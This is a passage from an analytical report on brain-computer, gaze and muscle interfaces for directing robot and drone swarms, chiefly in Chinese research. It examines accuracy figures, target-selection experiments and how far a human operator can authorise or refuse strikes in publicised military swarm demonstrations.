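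The same rule would be bad for authorising a strike, because the group could carry on with an attack the operator had rejected if the robots' combined weight was greater. The patent claims that the operator's chosen strategy fully embodies the operator's intention, but the robots can still outweigh that intention in the final calculation. For the operator to have a real choice, a refusal would have to be binding, even if the system still averaged opinions about routes and search areas.

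According to a GitHub description of what appears to be the same simulator, the operator can help choose a strategy and can also take control of a single robot at any time. The description lists an Emotiv Epoc, the commercial headset that Suresh and Schwager had used. Direct control could give the operator more influence over a robot than a vote in the group's decision would, but only over one robot at a time.

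*A Shared Control Framework for Human-Multirobot Foraging With Brain-Computer Interface* applies the same method to foraging, in which robots search for objects and collect them. The operator again expresses an opinion through the BCI, and the robots use the person's experience to cooperate better. Foraging resembles a military search in some ways, but robots that collect the wrong object can correct the mistake by putting it back.

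### Menus and formations in other Chinese research

Other Chinese systems leave more of the choice to the operator but limit the options. *Combination of Augmented Reality Based Brain-Computer Interface and EyeTracking for Control* (2024), a study with Chinese state funding, describes a system that displays a menu in a Microsoft HoloLens 2 headset for operators who need both hands for something else. The system detects the brain's response when the eyes settle on an item, rather than a response to flicker. In an online test with a group of robots, it recognised 90.67% of selections correctly (standard deviation 6.80 percentage points, if the paper follows the usual notation). Since an eye tracker alone could show which item the operator was looking at, the EEG is useful only if it helps to distinguish a deliberate selection from a glance.

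Researchers at Beijing Institute of Technology gave the operator more continuous control over a group in *Brain controlled multi robot at servo control level* (2022), where the person influences the robots' direction, speed and formation. One controller moves the leader, another moves the followers, and a planner arranges the formation. The controllers use model predictive control, which repeatedly predicts the next few moments of movement and looks for the best command within set limits. A robot can therefore follow the person's instruction as closely as safety allows. In experiments with people and real robots, the system followed all three kinds of instruction while keeping the robots safe.

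Northwestern Polytechnical University's 2020 patent application, *Novel unmanned aerial vehicle group brain-computer cooperative intelligent control method*, covers three ways for an operator to select a drone formation: imagining a movement, looking at a flickering display or blinking deliberately. A computer identifies the choice and sends the instruction, and the drones coordinate with each other to change formation. The inventors argue that drones following preset plans perform poorly in unfamiliar surroundings, and that controlling a single drone by brain signals for a long time tires the operator. They therefore ask the operator for a decision only when the formation needs to change.

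The university publicly demonstrated a working system in December 2025 at an event in Xi'an hosted by People's Daily Online. An operator in an EEG cap looked at a flickering block on a screen and a drone swarm changed formation, according to Northwestern Polytechnical University's *Professor Xie Songyun’s Team from the School of Artificial Intelligence’s Brain-Controlled Drone* (2025). Xie, who is also an inventor on the 2020 application, leads a team that has worked in the field since 2002. The university says the technology has its first applications, is moving quickly towards the market, and could later be used in robotics, medical rehabilitation and education.

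The demonstration closely matches the patent application, since the operator selects a formation and the drones carry it out. The university's account doesn't give the accuracy, the number of drones or the available formations. Drone light shows change formation just as smoothly without an operator, so the demonstration would be stronger if an audience member named a formation just before each of twenty trials and the researchers counted how often the swarm formed the right one.

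### A brain-controlled reconnaissance drone

The Chinese study with the clearest battlefield purpose used a single drone. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at Beijing Institute of Technology built a brain-controlled system for flying a drone remotely and proposed using it for battlefield reconnaissance. Their paper, *Remote Brain-controlled Unmanned Aerial Vehicle System Based on Brain-machine Interface*, appeared in *Acta Armamentarii*, a journal of the China Ordnance Society. Eight participants used the system for navigation tasks, with an average completion rate of 0.95 and an average time of 100.46 seconds. These results were significantly better than those with an open-loop version.

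In an open-loop system, the drone carries out each command without using the result to adjust its movement. If the operator selects "forward" and a crosswind pushes the drone two metres to the left, the drone completes the command but ends up facing a wall instead of a doorway. A closed loop feeds data on the drone's actual movement back to the control software, which can then correct the drift. If the operator is part of the loop, as the term "human-machine closed loop" implies, they can also see where the drone has gone and choose a new command.

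Feedback of this kind can limit the harm from a misread brain signal. If the software mistakes "left" for "right", the operator sees the wrong turn and reverses it, losing a few seconds. This works only if the operator notices the mistake while the drone still has room to turn. Between buildings, a delay of four seconds per selection could be too long, so the software would have to avoid the walls without waiting for the operator.

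A companion paper by Liu, Ming and colleagues (2024), *Remote-Oriented Brain-Controlled Unmanned Aerial Vehicle for IoT*, identifies spatial perception and control as the main difficulties of remote brain control. Their system combines a closed-loop controller with a display that evokes visual brain responses. It improved performance, helped the drone adapt to different environments and significantly reduced the user's workload. This paper proposes civilian uses in search and rescue, traffic monitoring and power-line inspection. The same interface could serve civilian or military purposes, because in both the operator only has to tell the drone where to go.

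Each participant took well over a minute and a half to fly one drone through a task using brain signals. At that pace, an operator would need more than half an hour to fly twenty drones through the same task one at a time. A swarm version would have to leave navigation to software, and the operator would go back to choosing from a menu of areas, formations or tasks.

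## Can an operator choose a target with a brain signal?

The brain-control menus described so far hold fixed options, such as a list of formations, that designers wrote in advance. Vehicles in a valley appear, move and leave, so an operator can choose one by looking at it only if a flickering option moves with the vehicle.

*UAV Target Detection and Tracking Integrating a Dynamic Brain–Computer Interface* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an operator pick out a particular object on the ground with a brain signal. This comes closer to target selection than systems that change formations, but it steers the camera of one drone and doesn't direct a swarm or a weapon. The team came from Wuhan University of Technology, an equipment company in Wuhan, Beijing Institute of Technology in Zhuhai, and the Ordnance Sergeants School of the PLA's Army Engineering University.

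### A flickering box on every vehicle

A small computer on the drone searches each video frame for vehicles, using a modified version of the detection program YOLOv11. The team trained this program on 2,850 aerial photographs taken from 50 to 120 metres up. A second program, DeepSort, gives each vehicle an identity number. It keeps the number matched to the same vehicle across frames by predicting where the vehicle will go next and comparing its appearance with earlier frames.

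The ground station then draws a coloured box over each vehicle in the video. Each box fades in and out at its own rate, between 8 and 17 times a second, and moves with its vehicle. The operator looks at the box on the vehicle they want, and software identifies the box from the matching rhythm in the EEG. The ground station sends the choice to the drone, where motors turn the camera to keep that vehicle in the middle of the picture. The operator can look elsewhere while the software keeps tracking it.

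The identity numbers matter as much as the brain signal. If the software swapped the numbers of two trucks as they passed each other, the camera would follow the wrong truck even if the software had read the brain signal correctly. Wang and colleagues report that the tracker kept every number correct in the video segments used in the EEG tests.

A vehicle could lose its number in harder footage. DeepSort typically drops a vehicle after about 30 frames without a match, which is about half a second at the detector's speed of 59 frames a second. A truck that drove under trees for longer would probably get a new number, and the operator would have to choose it again. The team acknowledges that recognising vehicles after a long disappearance needs more work.

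### What the experiments measured

In the main experiment, ten volunteers aged 19 to 30, all with some basic training, sat about 60 centimetres from a monitor and wore an EEG cap with dry electrodes. They watched drone footage of traffic, with up to nine vehicles to choose from. A blue box marked one vehicle for two seconds, then all the boxes flickered for four seconds, and the volunteer rested for two seconds.

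From one second of EEG, the software identified the right vehicle 91.48% of the time on average, compared with 11% for guessing among nine. Individual results ranged from 79.63% to 100%. With 1.8 seconds of EEG, the average rose to 97.40%.

Training, or the selection of participants, made a considerable difference. When Wang and colleagues added five untrained people, the one-second average fell to 85.31%, which implies that those five averaged only about 73%.

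The team then tested the system with real hardware, mounting the drone on a mechanical rig that imitated flight movements, above a screen showing traffic filmed from about 50 metres. They did not fly it because they could not guarantee safety with consumer-grade parts in a complex electromagnetic environment. The three best participants made 54 selections each, using 1.2 seconds of EEG. The software got 149 of the 162 right, or 91.98%. The camera turned to whichever vehicle the software identified, so participants could see its mistakes.

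The three best participants averaged 97.5% accuracy in the earlier experiment but 91.98% on the hardware, with the same 1.2 seconds of EEG. Their error rate therefore roughly tripled, from 2.5% to 8.0%, though with so few people some of that increase may be chance. The drop doesn't show in the two headline figures, 91.48% and 91.98%, because only the second is limited to the best participants.

The one-second figure covers only the EEG recording that the software analyses, not the time a person needs to find the vehicle. The paper gives two information transfer rates for the hardware test, 42.42 bits a minute in the text and 101.06 in the results table. For the whole eight-second trial, the standard formula gives about 19 bits a minute.

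The blue box marked the vehicle participants had to choose, so the experiment measures how well software can recover a choice the researchers had already made. It doesn't show whether a person under time pressure would choose the radar truck rather than a crane.

Wang and colleagues' trials also don't show whether the software can distinguish selecting a vehicle from looking at it, because every trial had an assigned target and none asked participants to inspect a vehicle without selecting it. The team preferred EEG to an eye tracker because operators constantly glance at things they don't want to select. They argue that quick glances should have no effect because the brain needs time to settle into a flicker's rhythm, which took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in their recordings. That is plausible for a quick glance, but not for a longer look at a truck to see whether it carries a radar.

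### How often would the camera follow the wrong vehicle?

At 91.48% accuracy, about one selection in 12 is wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that five selections in a row are all correct is 0.9148⁵, or 64%. For 20 selections it is 17%.

Accuracy varied widely between people. The weakest of the ten trained participants, at 79.63% accuracy, would make five selections without an error only 32% of the time. An armed force could test candidates and choose the most accurate as operators, but this would leave it with fewer eligible people.

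An operator can reduce errors by selecting the vehicle twice, with the software acting only if both readings agree. Both are correct in 83.7% of attempts (0.9148²). Both are wrong in 0.7%, but the camera follows the wrong vehicle only if both readings pick the same wrong one. If errors were spread evenly across the other eight vehicles, this would happen in about 0.1% of attempts. In the remaining attempts the readings disagree, and the operator has to start again.

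| Method | Right vehicle | Wrong vehicle | No result | Average EEG time per accepted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One selection of 1.0 second | 91.5% | 8.5% | None | 1.0 second |
| Two matching selections, with errors spread evenly | 83.7% | 0.1% | 16.2% | 2.4 seconds |
| Two matching selections, with errors always on the same vehicle | 83.7% | 0.7% | 15.6% | 2.4 seconds |
| One selection of 1.8 seconds | 97.4% | 2.6% | None | 1.8 seconds |

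The first and last rows are measured, and the middle two are calculated from the first. A single longer look removes more than two-thirds of the errors and adds less than a second of recording. Requiring two matching selections removes at least nine-tenths of the errors, but about one attempt in six produces no result. The operator also has to look away or wait between the two selections, and the table doesn't include that time.

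With confirmation, five accepted choices in a row would all be correct at least 96% of the time. The real benefit probably lies between the two middle rows, because the few mistakes in the study were mainly between neighbouring frequencies, such as 8 and 9 hertz. Designers could give every vehicle a new frequency for the second selection, so that the software would be less likely to confuse the same two vehicles twice.

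Confirming the selection catches misread brain signals, but it doesn't help when the operator has misidentified the target. An operator who thinks a crane is a radar will select the crane both times. To correct the mistake, they would need better evidence about the vehicle. The camera could, for example, zoom in between the two selections, though this would take several more seconds.

### Vehicles without a box

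The operator can choose only among objects that the detector has found. Wang and colleagues labelled only vehicles in their training photographs. In the valley, such a detector might put boxes on the radar truck, a tractor and a bus, but not on a radar standing on its own legs or on the people beside it. If netting hid the truck from the detector, the operator could not select it by looking at it.

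If the detector put a box on a camouflaged truck only half the time, an operator with the study's one-second accuracy would select the truck about 46% of the time (0.5 × 0.9148). Even a perfect brain reading could raise this only to 50%. Accuracy measured only on vehicles that already have boxes does not account for the vehicles the detector misses.

The number of boxes is another limit. The tests used nine frequencies, which the software assigned to vehicles in the order they entered the picture. On a road with twelve vehicles, the operator would be unable to select the last three to appear. The coding scheme also varies the starting point of each flicker, which could in principle provide 36 combinations, but the study did not test whether people could select one vehicle among 36 flickering boxes.

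The published design also has no "none of these" option for when the operator decides that every box is on the wrong object. A safe version, like the fixed menus, would need a minimum score before it accepted a choice.

Wang and colleagues present the operator as a remedy for unreliable machine vision, but the operator can correct only some of its errors. A person can tell the camera which of several detected vehicles to follow when software alone might drift to another. However, the same machine vision produces the list of vehicles, so the person can't select one that the detector missed.

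A different brain signal might help with missed objects. The EEG shows a characteristic response when people spot something they have been searching for, even if no box is flickering. Shi, Bi and colleagues tested this at Beijing Institute of Technology in *Low-Quality Video Target Detection Based on EEG Signal Using Eye Movement Alignment* (2024). Eight students watched 20-second videos that imitated a drone's view of the sea. Half the videos contained an aircraft or an aircraft carrier partly hidden by clouds, waves or islands.

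Software could use one second of EEG to distinguish the moment a viewer found the target from an earlier moment in the same video, with an average accuracy of 84.56%. Such a system could mark an object that the detector missed and draw a box around it.

The method is not ready to let an operator choose a target. Shi and colleagues had made the videos, so they knew where the target was and could work out when a viewer had found it by checking when the eyes began to follow it. In the field, nobody would know where the hidden target was. They also analysed the recordings after the task rather than during it. If the software wrongly reported a discovery in 15% of the seconds when there was nothing to find, it would raise about nine false alarms a minute.

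Using such a response to trigger an action would be much riskier than using it to add a box. *Research on Security of Low-altitude Brain-Computer Interface and Human-Machine Integration Technology* (Dai and Zhang, 2025) describes a defence against illegal drones in which the P300 response could automatically start countermeasures such as radio jamming. The P300 can appear before the operator has decided what the object is or what to do about it, and the operator cannot choose to withhold it. Such a system would use the operator to detect drones without giving them a real choice about whether to start countermeasures.

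### From a quiet room to the field

Chinese researchers have used brain signals to control real aircraft, but for simpler orders than choosing a target. Li, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *A group brain-controlled method for UAVs using a hybrid paradigm*, had pairs of people fly two small quadcopters indoors. Participants set the drones' direction and formation with hand movements, which the software read from brain and muscle signals, and looked at flickering lights to make the drones hover or land. The system recognised 88.89% of commands.

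In the Wuhan hardware test, the rig shook the drone but not the participant, who sat in front of a screen. A soldier in a moving vehicle would be shaken too, and head movements can shift dry electrodes against the scalp. The participants were also told to blink as little as possible, which is hard to do for an hour, and a soldier who has to watch the surroundings cannot stare at a screen for long.

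*A Convolutional Block Attention Module and Multi-band Fusion Network* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the best indication of how portable equipment performs. The team, based mainly at Beijing Institute of Technology, used augmented-reality glasses, eight dry electrodes and a small processor to control an uncrewed ground vehicle. The glasses displayed six flickering commands, including forward, backward, left turn and right turn.

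The team's software recognised 93.84% of selections in a standard set of laboratory recordings. With the glasses and dry electrodes, accuracy fell to 74.43%. When two people used the system to control the vehicle, accuracy averaged 65%, even though the researchers had picked them for doing well in an initial screening. Two participants are too few for a reliable estimate, and Zhang and colleagues present the test only as a feasibility check.

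At 65% accuracy, five commands in a row would all be correct only 12% of the time. Confirmation also becomes much less practical, because two successive readings would disagree in about 55% of attempts. The noisier signal seems a more likely cause of the errors than the small processor, which classified each signal in less than a tenth of a second. A standard decoding method that needs little computing power did worse in the same test, at 40%.

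The Wuhan system divides the computing differently, with the drone's processor finding the vehicles and a workstation with a powerful graphics card reading the EEG and drawing the flicker. Wang and colleagues made the detector lighter to run on the drone, raising its speed from 32 to 59 frames a second. Soldiers on foot would need to replace the workstation with something they could carry.

Delay could also put a box on the wrong vehicle. The team kept the time from camera to command below 50 milliseconds and warned that the boxes would slip off their targets if detection took more than 100 milliseconds. If a poor radio link delayed the boxes by half a second relative to the video, a box on a truck moving at 15 metres a second would trail it by 7.5 metres and, on a busy road, might cover the car behind.

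Daylight is a problem for both monitors and augmented-reality glasses. Wang and colleagues expect bright surroundings to weaken the flicker on a monitor and suggest using the glasses instead. But Zhang and colleagues report that the signal-to-noise ratio is 30% to 50% lower with such glasses than with a monitor. In their tests of a standard decoding method, accuracy with white flicker fell from 72% in the dark to 56% at the brightest setting. Red flicker reached 58% at that setting, so they recommend changing the colour to suit the light, though the gain would be small.

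Long missions would add fatigue. The Wuhan design limits it by requiring only a short look for each selection, after which the tracker takes over. Another approach is to use less flicker. In a study of robot control, *Enhanced Brain-Controlled Mobile Robot Based on SE-VEP Paradigm With Single Stimulus* (2025), users gave a design with one flickering stimulus a fatigue score of 2.8, compared with 4.1 for a conventional design. However, a single stimulus would be hard to combine with a separate box on every vehicle. None of these experiments tested people who were frightened or short of sleep.

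Military researchers have proposed using the technology in combat anyway. *Brain Computer Interface Technology for Future Battlefield* (Xiong, Ma and colleagues, 2023) outlines a system that combines flickering stimuli with a soldier's helmet, portable computer and firearm. Soldiers would direct drone swarms and other equipment hands-free, while algorithms combine battlefield information and help with decisions. A blog post about the paper, *Brain Computer Interface for Future Battlefield BCI with Unmanned Agents* (2023), says the researchers work at a Hangzhou institute that belongs to the state-owned arms maker China South Industries Group, and notes that there is no prototype. The proposal indicates what a defence company would like to build, but doesn't show that a soldier could select a target this way while walking, aiming or under fire.

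### Interference and attack

The electrical equipment in military vehicles and command posts can disturb an EEG recording. Dai and Zhang, from a police university and a telecommunications university in Beijing, write that electromagnetic interference reduces signal quality by 40% to 60% and decoding accuracy by 20% to 30%. They also report an average accuracy of 75% for controlling movement outdoors. These figures fit the general pattern, but they are weak evidence because the paper cites no source for them and describes no experiment.

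The security risks they describe depend less on exact numbers. An attacker might take over the drone's radio link, feed the drone false satellite positions, or intercept and alter unencrypted brain signals. In a system like the one from Wuhan, the ground station sends the operator's choice as a command that identifies one vehicle, so an attacker could send the camera to another vehicle by changing that identifier, without understanding the EEG.

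The operator would notice the camera turning to the wrong vehicle if the video was genuine and they were still watching, but the design encourages them to look away once tracking has begun. An enemy could also attack the detector with decoys, without breaking into the system. Nine decoys that entered the picture before the real truck would take all nine flickering boxes.

Dai and Zhang recommend encryption, checks for unusual commands, and backup hardware. They also suggest comparing the brain signal with expected behaviour and switching to manual control when the two differ too much. If brain control failed altogether, the drone could follow a preset safe route. These protections are sensible for a drone inspecting a power line, but in an attack, a system that compares the signal with expected behaviour could mistake an operator's sudden decision to abandon a target for a fault.

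Manual control also requires free hands, and a main reason for using a brain signal is that the operator's hands are busy. A physical stop switch would be easier to reach than a full set of controls, and it would still work if sweat or a loose electrode had ruined the EEG. Dai and Zhang warn that if interference or a software error causes a brain-controlled drone to injure someone, it will be hard to establish who is liable.

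Some specialists doubt that brain interfaces will matter much for small drones. Jolivet (2025), a neuroscientist at Maastricht University, argues in *The Future Interface of Neurotechnologies, Security and Drone Warfare* that attack drones will probably operate in swarms under mostly or entirely automatic control, because people are too slow to guide the final approach. Jolivet describes the analysis as speculative.

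The argument about speed is strong for the last seconds of an attack, when even a 1.2-second reading may take too long, but weaker for choosing a target several minutes earlier, when the operator may have time for two selections and a closer picture. Jolivet does see one possible role in the air, for a fighter jet crew member who directs accompanying drones. That person's hands may well be busy, which is the situation Wang and colleagues had in mind. But their study didn't compare the brain signal with a touchscreen or a mouse, so it gives no reason to prefer EEG for an operator sitting at a desk with both hands free.

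## How do muscle, gaze and brain control compare on the same swarm?

To compare input devices fairly, researchers would need the same people to direct the same swarm with each device in turn. They could do this on NUDT's test bed, the Dynamic Visualization Research Platform for Multimodal Human-Swarm Interaction. *DVRP-MHSI* (2024) describes the platform and demonstrates muscle, gaze and brain control on it, but uses each device for a different task. The demonstrations therefore show more about what users can express with each device than about which device works best.

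### Small robots on a touchscreen

The test bed uses small, cheap robots with wheels that let them move in any direction without turning first. They drive on touchscreens that display the scene beneath them, so a researcher can add an obstacle or change the terrain without building anything. The screens also recognise touch gestures and the shapes of objects placed on them. One workstation handles the robots' communications and another runs the human interface.

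Researchers can use a control panel to check the robots' status, design scenarios and control the robots remotely. The panel also accepts input from an EEG cap, a muscle-sensing wristband and an eye tracker, so researchers can switch between these devices without changing the robots or their software.

*DVRP-MHSI* argues for keeping a person involved because swarm behaviour is hard to predict, a person may have intuition or knowledge that the robots lack, and someone has to take responsibility for critical decisions. The demonstrations tested only steering, which is enough for a person who knows that a road is flooded and wants the robots to go around it. A person who is responsible for a critical decision needs evidence about it and the power to refuse.

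### Three demonstrations

In the brain-control demonstration, the user looked at one of 40 areas that flickered at rates between 8 and 16 hertz. Software identified the area from the user's SSVEP response, and the robots gathered there. If the frequencies were evenly spaced, neighbouring areas would differ by only about 0.2 hertz, so the user might have to look at an area for several seconds.

For muscle control, the user moved ten robots with a wristband that recognised five gestures, one for "stop" and four for directions. This added about 0.5 seconds of delay. In that time, a robot moving at 20 centimetres a second would travel 10 centimetres, which hardly matters on a touchscreen, but one of NUDT's fixed-wing drones would cover almost ten metres at cruising speed.

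In the gaze demonstration, the user drew a path by looking along it, and three robots followed the path in formation.

Suppose an operator in the valley wants the swarm to reach the bridge without passing over the village. With the brain menu, the operator can select the bridge in one step, but software chooses the route and may send the swarm over the village. With the wristband, the operator can steer the swarm east, then north, then stop it, correcting mistakes along the way, but this takes continuous attention and at least three gestures. With gaze, the operator could draw a path around the village in a single command.

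### Drawing with the eyes

An eye tracker shines infrared light at the eyes and uses a camera to work out where the person is looking. It usually needs a short calibration first. At a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, an error of one degree shifts the estimated point by about a centimetre, which represents nearly 70 metres of ground on the valley map.

Drawing a path by gaze is harder than picking a point because the eyes tend to jump from place to place. The software has to join those places into a usable route. It also has to detect when the drawing starts and ends, or an operator who glances at the village to check that the route avoids it could add the village to the route.

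Designers call this the Midas touch problem. *The Midas Touch in Gaze vs. Hand Pointing* (2026) reports an error rate of 19.1% for gaze on a standard display. Almost all the errors were slips rather than timeouts. Removing clutter from the display reduced the rate only to 18.2%. Participants also rated their workload higher with gaze than with hand pointing (46.4 out of 100 compared with 38.9), as well as their frustration (43.6 compared with 31.4).

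Gaze can be faster than a brain signal, even one from electrodes inside the skull. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, a man with such an implant selected squares on a screen using each method. When the squares were about 4.5 centimetres wide, he conveyed 2.59 bits a second by gaze and 1.67 with the implant. His gaze rate fell to 0.80 when the squares were about two centimetres wide. These results come from only one person, but the drop suggests that gaze would suit selecting a large search area better than selecting one truck in a line of traffic. The eye tracker also needed recalibrating if he moved, someone moved the monitor or the lighting changed, all of which would happen often in a vehicle.

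Adding a second measurement may make gaze control more dependable. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing UAV Human-Machine Interaction With Multimodal Behavioral Data*, combined gaze with the operator's head position. In real drone tasks, their system averaged 92.5% control accuracy and a 1.106-second response time. It also gave more consistent results than manual operation, which they take as a sign that it depends less on the operator's skill. They suggest that checking the two signals against each other could eventually help detect faulty or manipulated input. The work was on controlling drones for jobs such as medical delivery and urban monitoring, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for directing a group.

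### What each channel can express

The table compares the three NUDT demonstrations. Its last column separates what the team demonstrated or measured from what follows from how each device works.

| | Muscle | Gaze | Brain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Five gestures | Any path the user can trace | 40 areas | Demonstrated |
| Meaning of a command | Move this way, or stop | Follow this route in formation | Gather here | Demonstrated |
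| Delay | About 0.5 seconds | The time needed to trace the path | Probably at least a second of EEG | Measured for muscle, inferred for the others |
| Hands free? | No, although the user holds nothing | Yes, but the eyes are busy | Yes, but the eyes are busy | Inferred |
| Level of influence | Steering | Steering | Steering | Inferred from the commands |

Gaze and brain control free the hands but occupy the eyes, a drawback for an operator who must examine a possible target. The muscle wristband leaves the eyes free, so an operator could in principle study a picture of the radar truck while holding the swarm back with a gesture.

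The number of options is a poor guide to how useful a channel is. With five gestures, an operator can repeat the direction gestures to reach places that a menu of forty areas does not list. The forty areas could also stand for targets instead of places, since the software would decode the brain signal in the same way. That would raise the operator's level of influence to choosing a target without any improvement in the brain-computer interface.

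### What a fair test would need

The demonstrations didn't compare accuracy or workload across the devices. The task and the number of robots also varied with the device, so even complete figures for all three would be hard to interpret. For example, a gaze user might report less effort than a wristband user only because drawing one path is easier than giving a series of directions.

*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) shows that the type of command can affect workload. Its 24 participants each controlled a simulated or physical group both by teleoperation and by directing a helper that herded the group like a sheepdog. Average workload was 9.66 on a 21-point scale with the helper and 11.87 with teleoperation. A fair comparison of devices would therefore need to use the same command for each. NUDT could, for example, ask people to send ten robots to one of five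 areas by gesture, gaze and brain signal, in random order, and record the time, errors and workload for each method.

Researchers have run this kind of comparison for other tasks. *NeuroGaze* (2025) compared three virtual-reality interfaces: EEG with gaze, hand gestures with gaze, and handheld controllers. People made fewer errors with EEG and gaze than with gestures and gaze (p = 0.041), but not significantly fewer than with the controllers. Overall workload didn't differ significantly among the three, although participants felt less time pressure with EEG and gaze. These results suggest that the main reason to use a brain signal instead of an ordinary controller is to keep the hands free.

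The closest Chinese equivalent is a study of a display for crews who work alongside drones. *Assessing optimal interaction for a cooperative operation interface of manned/unmanned aerial vehicle* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared on-screen buttons with touch gestures, voice commands and a combination of the two. It measured performance, eye movements and participants' ratings. The newer methods did significantly better than buttons. Touch with voice was best for switching between windows, and touch gestures alone were best for moving and closing them.

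That ranking is less certain than it looks, because each of the newer methods had its own tasks, which may explain some of the differences. For example, participants used touch to move the weapons window, voice to move the electromechanical systems window, and both to set an airspeed and move another window. None of the tasks involved directing a swarm or deciding on an attack, although one involved looking up information about weapons.

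NUDT's test bed has other limits as a guide to military swarms. Its robots move on a flat laboratory surface, with no wind or risk of falling, and their user sits within sight of them. They also rely on a central computer, so the operator could lose contact with the whole group at once if that computer failed or jamming cut its links. *DVRP-MHSI* acknowledges that its scenarios are narrow. Eumi (2025), in *SwarmChat*, credits the platform with trying to fill a gap in flexible testing, but considers research on combining several channels for swarm control to be at an early stage.

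### One task, three devices

The same NUDT group has since used all three devices in one firefighting task. In *HI-GVF*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wanted the operator to influence a group of robots without continuously driving them or turning one into a leader. The operator paused the robots with a gesture, drew a path by gaze and used the brain-computer interface to pick which robot to guide.

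The robots follow the path by means of a guiding vector field, which assigns a direction of travel to every point around it. In the simplest two-dimensional version, designers describe the path as the set of points where a function φ equals zero. The direction at any point is then

**v** = *E*∇φ − *k*φ∇φ.

Here ∇φ is the direction in which φ increases fastest, and *E* rotates it by 90 degrees so that the first term points along the path. The second term points back towards the path and grows with distance from it, and *k* sets its strength. For a straight path running east, φ can be the distance north of the path in metres. If *k* is 1, a robot half a metre north of the path heads about 27 degrees south of east, then turns towards due east as it nears the path.

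As in the group's 2021 work, an intention field combines what the operator wants with what the robots would do on their own, and another software layer prevents collisions. The operator doesn't have to place each robot, so a rough gaze path can be enough.

In the task, the operator redirected robots towards the most threatening target, which the robots had not seen. This is closer to choosing a target than the earlier demonstrations were, although the target was a fire. Zhu and colleagues compared losses from the fires with and without human involvement and found that their method improved performance. Because the three devices were used together, the result supports involving a person but doesn't show which device contributed most.

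### Choosing a channel for each command

Other teams have also stopped trying to control everything with one device. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Movement-Assisted Time–Frequency EEG Decoding for Multimodal Robotic Arm Control*, added eye-movement commands to imagined movement because EEG alone provided too few. The best figures for separate channels on a group of real drones come from Li and colleagues at Xi'an University of Technology, whose participants flew two quadcopters in pairs.

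In tests before the flights, the software recognised six hand movements with 79.20% accuracy and which of two flickering lights a person was looking at with 98.61%. This gap exaggerates the advantage of the lights, because the software had only two to tell apart. By the standard formula, a hand movement conveyed about 1.4 bits and a look at a light about 0.9. Results also varied greatly between people. For one participant, the software recognised only 55.65% of hand movements but every look at a light.

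Because the participants actually moved their hands, this form of brain control loses the advantage of leaving the hands free. It is also unclear how much the muscle signals added to the EEG, because the improved method also used more kinds of EEG information than the simpler method, which used only one and was 74.02% accurate.

During the flights, one person's command set the direction and the other's set the formation. Adding a second person made more commands available, but both people's commands had to be right for the drones to do what the pair wanted. At the overall accuracy of 88.89%, that would happen about 79% of the time if errors were independent.

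Li and colleagues reserved the more accurate channel for landing and hovering, where a missed command could cause a crash. Stopping a strike would also call for the more accurate channel, but an operator watching the target would find it awkward to look at a flickering light. Gestures leave the eyes free, as in the NUDT firefighting task, but occupy a hand.

A muscle signal from the face could avoid both problems. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) tested such a signal in Tokyo with 30 people who controlled simulated kitchen robots. In the modes that used all three channels, participants selected an object with their gaze, chose an action by imagining movement, and could cancel the action by clenching their jaw, but only before the robot began it. An operator with the same control over an armed swarm could cancel an order before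 the drones acted on it, but would need another way to stop an attack already under way.

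## What does one operator do in the swarms China has shown in public?

The swarms shown on Chinese television are far larger than those in the laboratory studies, but their operators seem to work at ordinary screens. In January 2026 the state broadcaster, CCTV, showed an NUDT test and reported that one person could control more than 200 fixed-wing drones. In March it showed Atlas, a system from the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), in which one operator can manage up to 96 drones. In both cases, CCTV explained much more about the drones than about the operator.

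### The 200-drone test

Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), analysts at the Asia Society, date the NUDT broadcast to 20 January. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), one of the fullest English accounts, draws on the South China Morning Post. The footage showed researchers following the live status of several drones on a screen. After long training in simulators and real flights, each drone could reportedly switch between reconnaissance, distraction and attack.

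The drones took off from vehicles called Swarm I. Each can launch 48, according to a Tom's Hardware article that 3DTested reposted, so a swarm of more than 200 would need at least five vehicles. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at NUDT, told CCTV that every drone carries its own algorithm and that they work together through "autonomous negotiation". Some scout, some jam the enemy or act as decoys, and others attack.

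Xiang didn't explain how the drones negotiate. Engineers often use a kind of auction, in which each drone bids for a task based on how easily it could do it. Suppose drone A is two kilometres from the radar truck and five from the bridge, while drone B is three kilometres from each. A wins the truck and B takes the bridge, so they fly a total of five kilometres, compared with eight if they swapped tasks. If A crashes, the remaining drones bid again.

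An auction determines which drone attacks the truck, but the attack must first be on the list of tasks. The operator might add it after looking at a picture, or software might add it whenever a drone detects a vehicle of the right type. The drones would divide the work the same way in either case, and it isn't clear from CCTV's account which method NUDT used.

The claim about the operator is also less definite than the headlines. Rediff quotes CCTV as saying that "even a single person can control" such a swarm, which describes what the system can do and not necessarily what happened that day. Foreign accounts generally described this person as a soldier, although the people at the screen were researchers.

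Flying 200 fixed-wing drones together was not new either. Ma Jun wrote in the Chinese edition of Global Times that China and the United States took turns breaking the record between 2015 and 2017, until CETC set it at 200. The newer claims are about how the drones divide roles, how they cope with jamming and how few people it takes to operate them.

### Atlas

Atlas consists of a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), the shot list and script for the footage, describes a range test with three targets that looked alike. The system scouted the area, identified one target as a command vehicle, opened the launcher and released a drone every three seconds. A drone then locked on to that target and hit it. At that rate, launching a full load of 48 drones would take 141 seconds.

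The script and Zhang Wei, the engineer in the footage, differ slightly on the order of events. In the script, the system identifies the target before launching the swarm. Zhang says, apparently with drones already in the air, that the swarm has "autonomously identified" the command vehicle and that an autonomous strike will follow. Both accounts could be true if reconnaissance drones went first and attack drones later, since the system lets users choose the order.

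Whether the attack drones launched before or after the swarm identified its target affects how easily a person could have prevented the attack. If they were still in the launcher, someone could have kept them there. If they were already flying, stopping them would have required a radio command they could receive and were programmed to obey.

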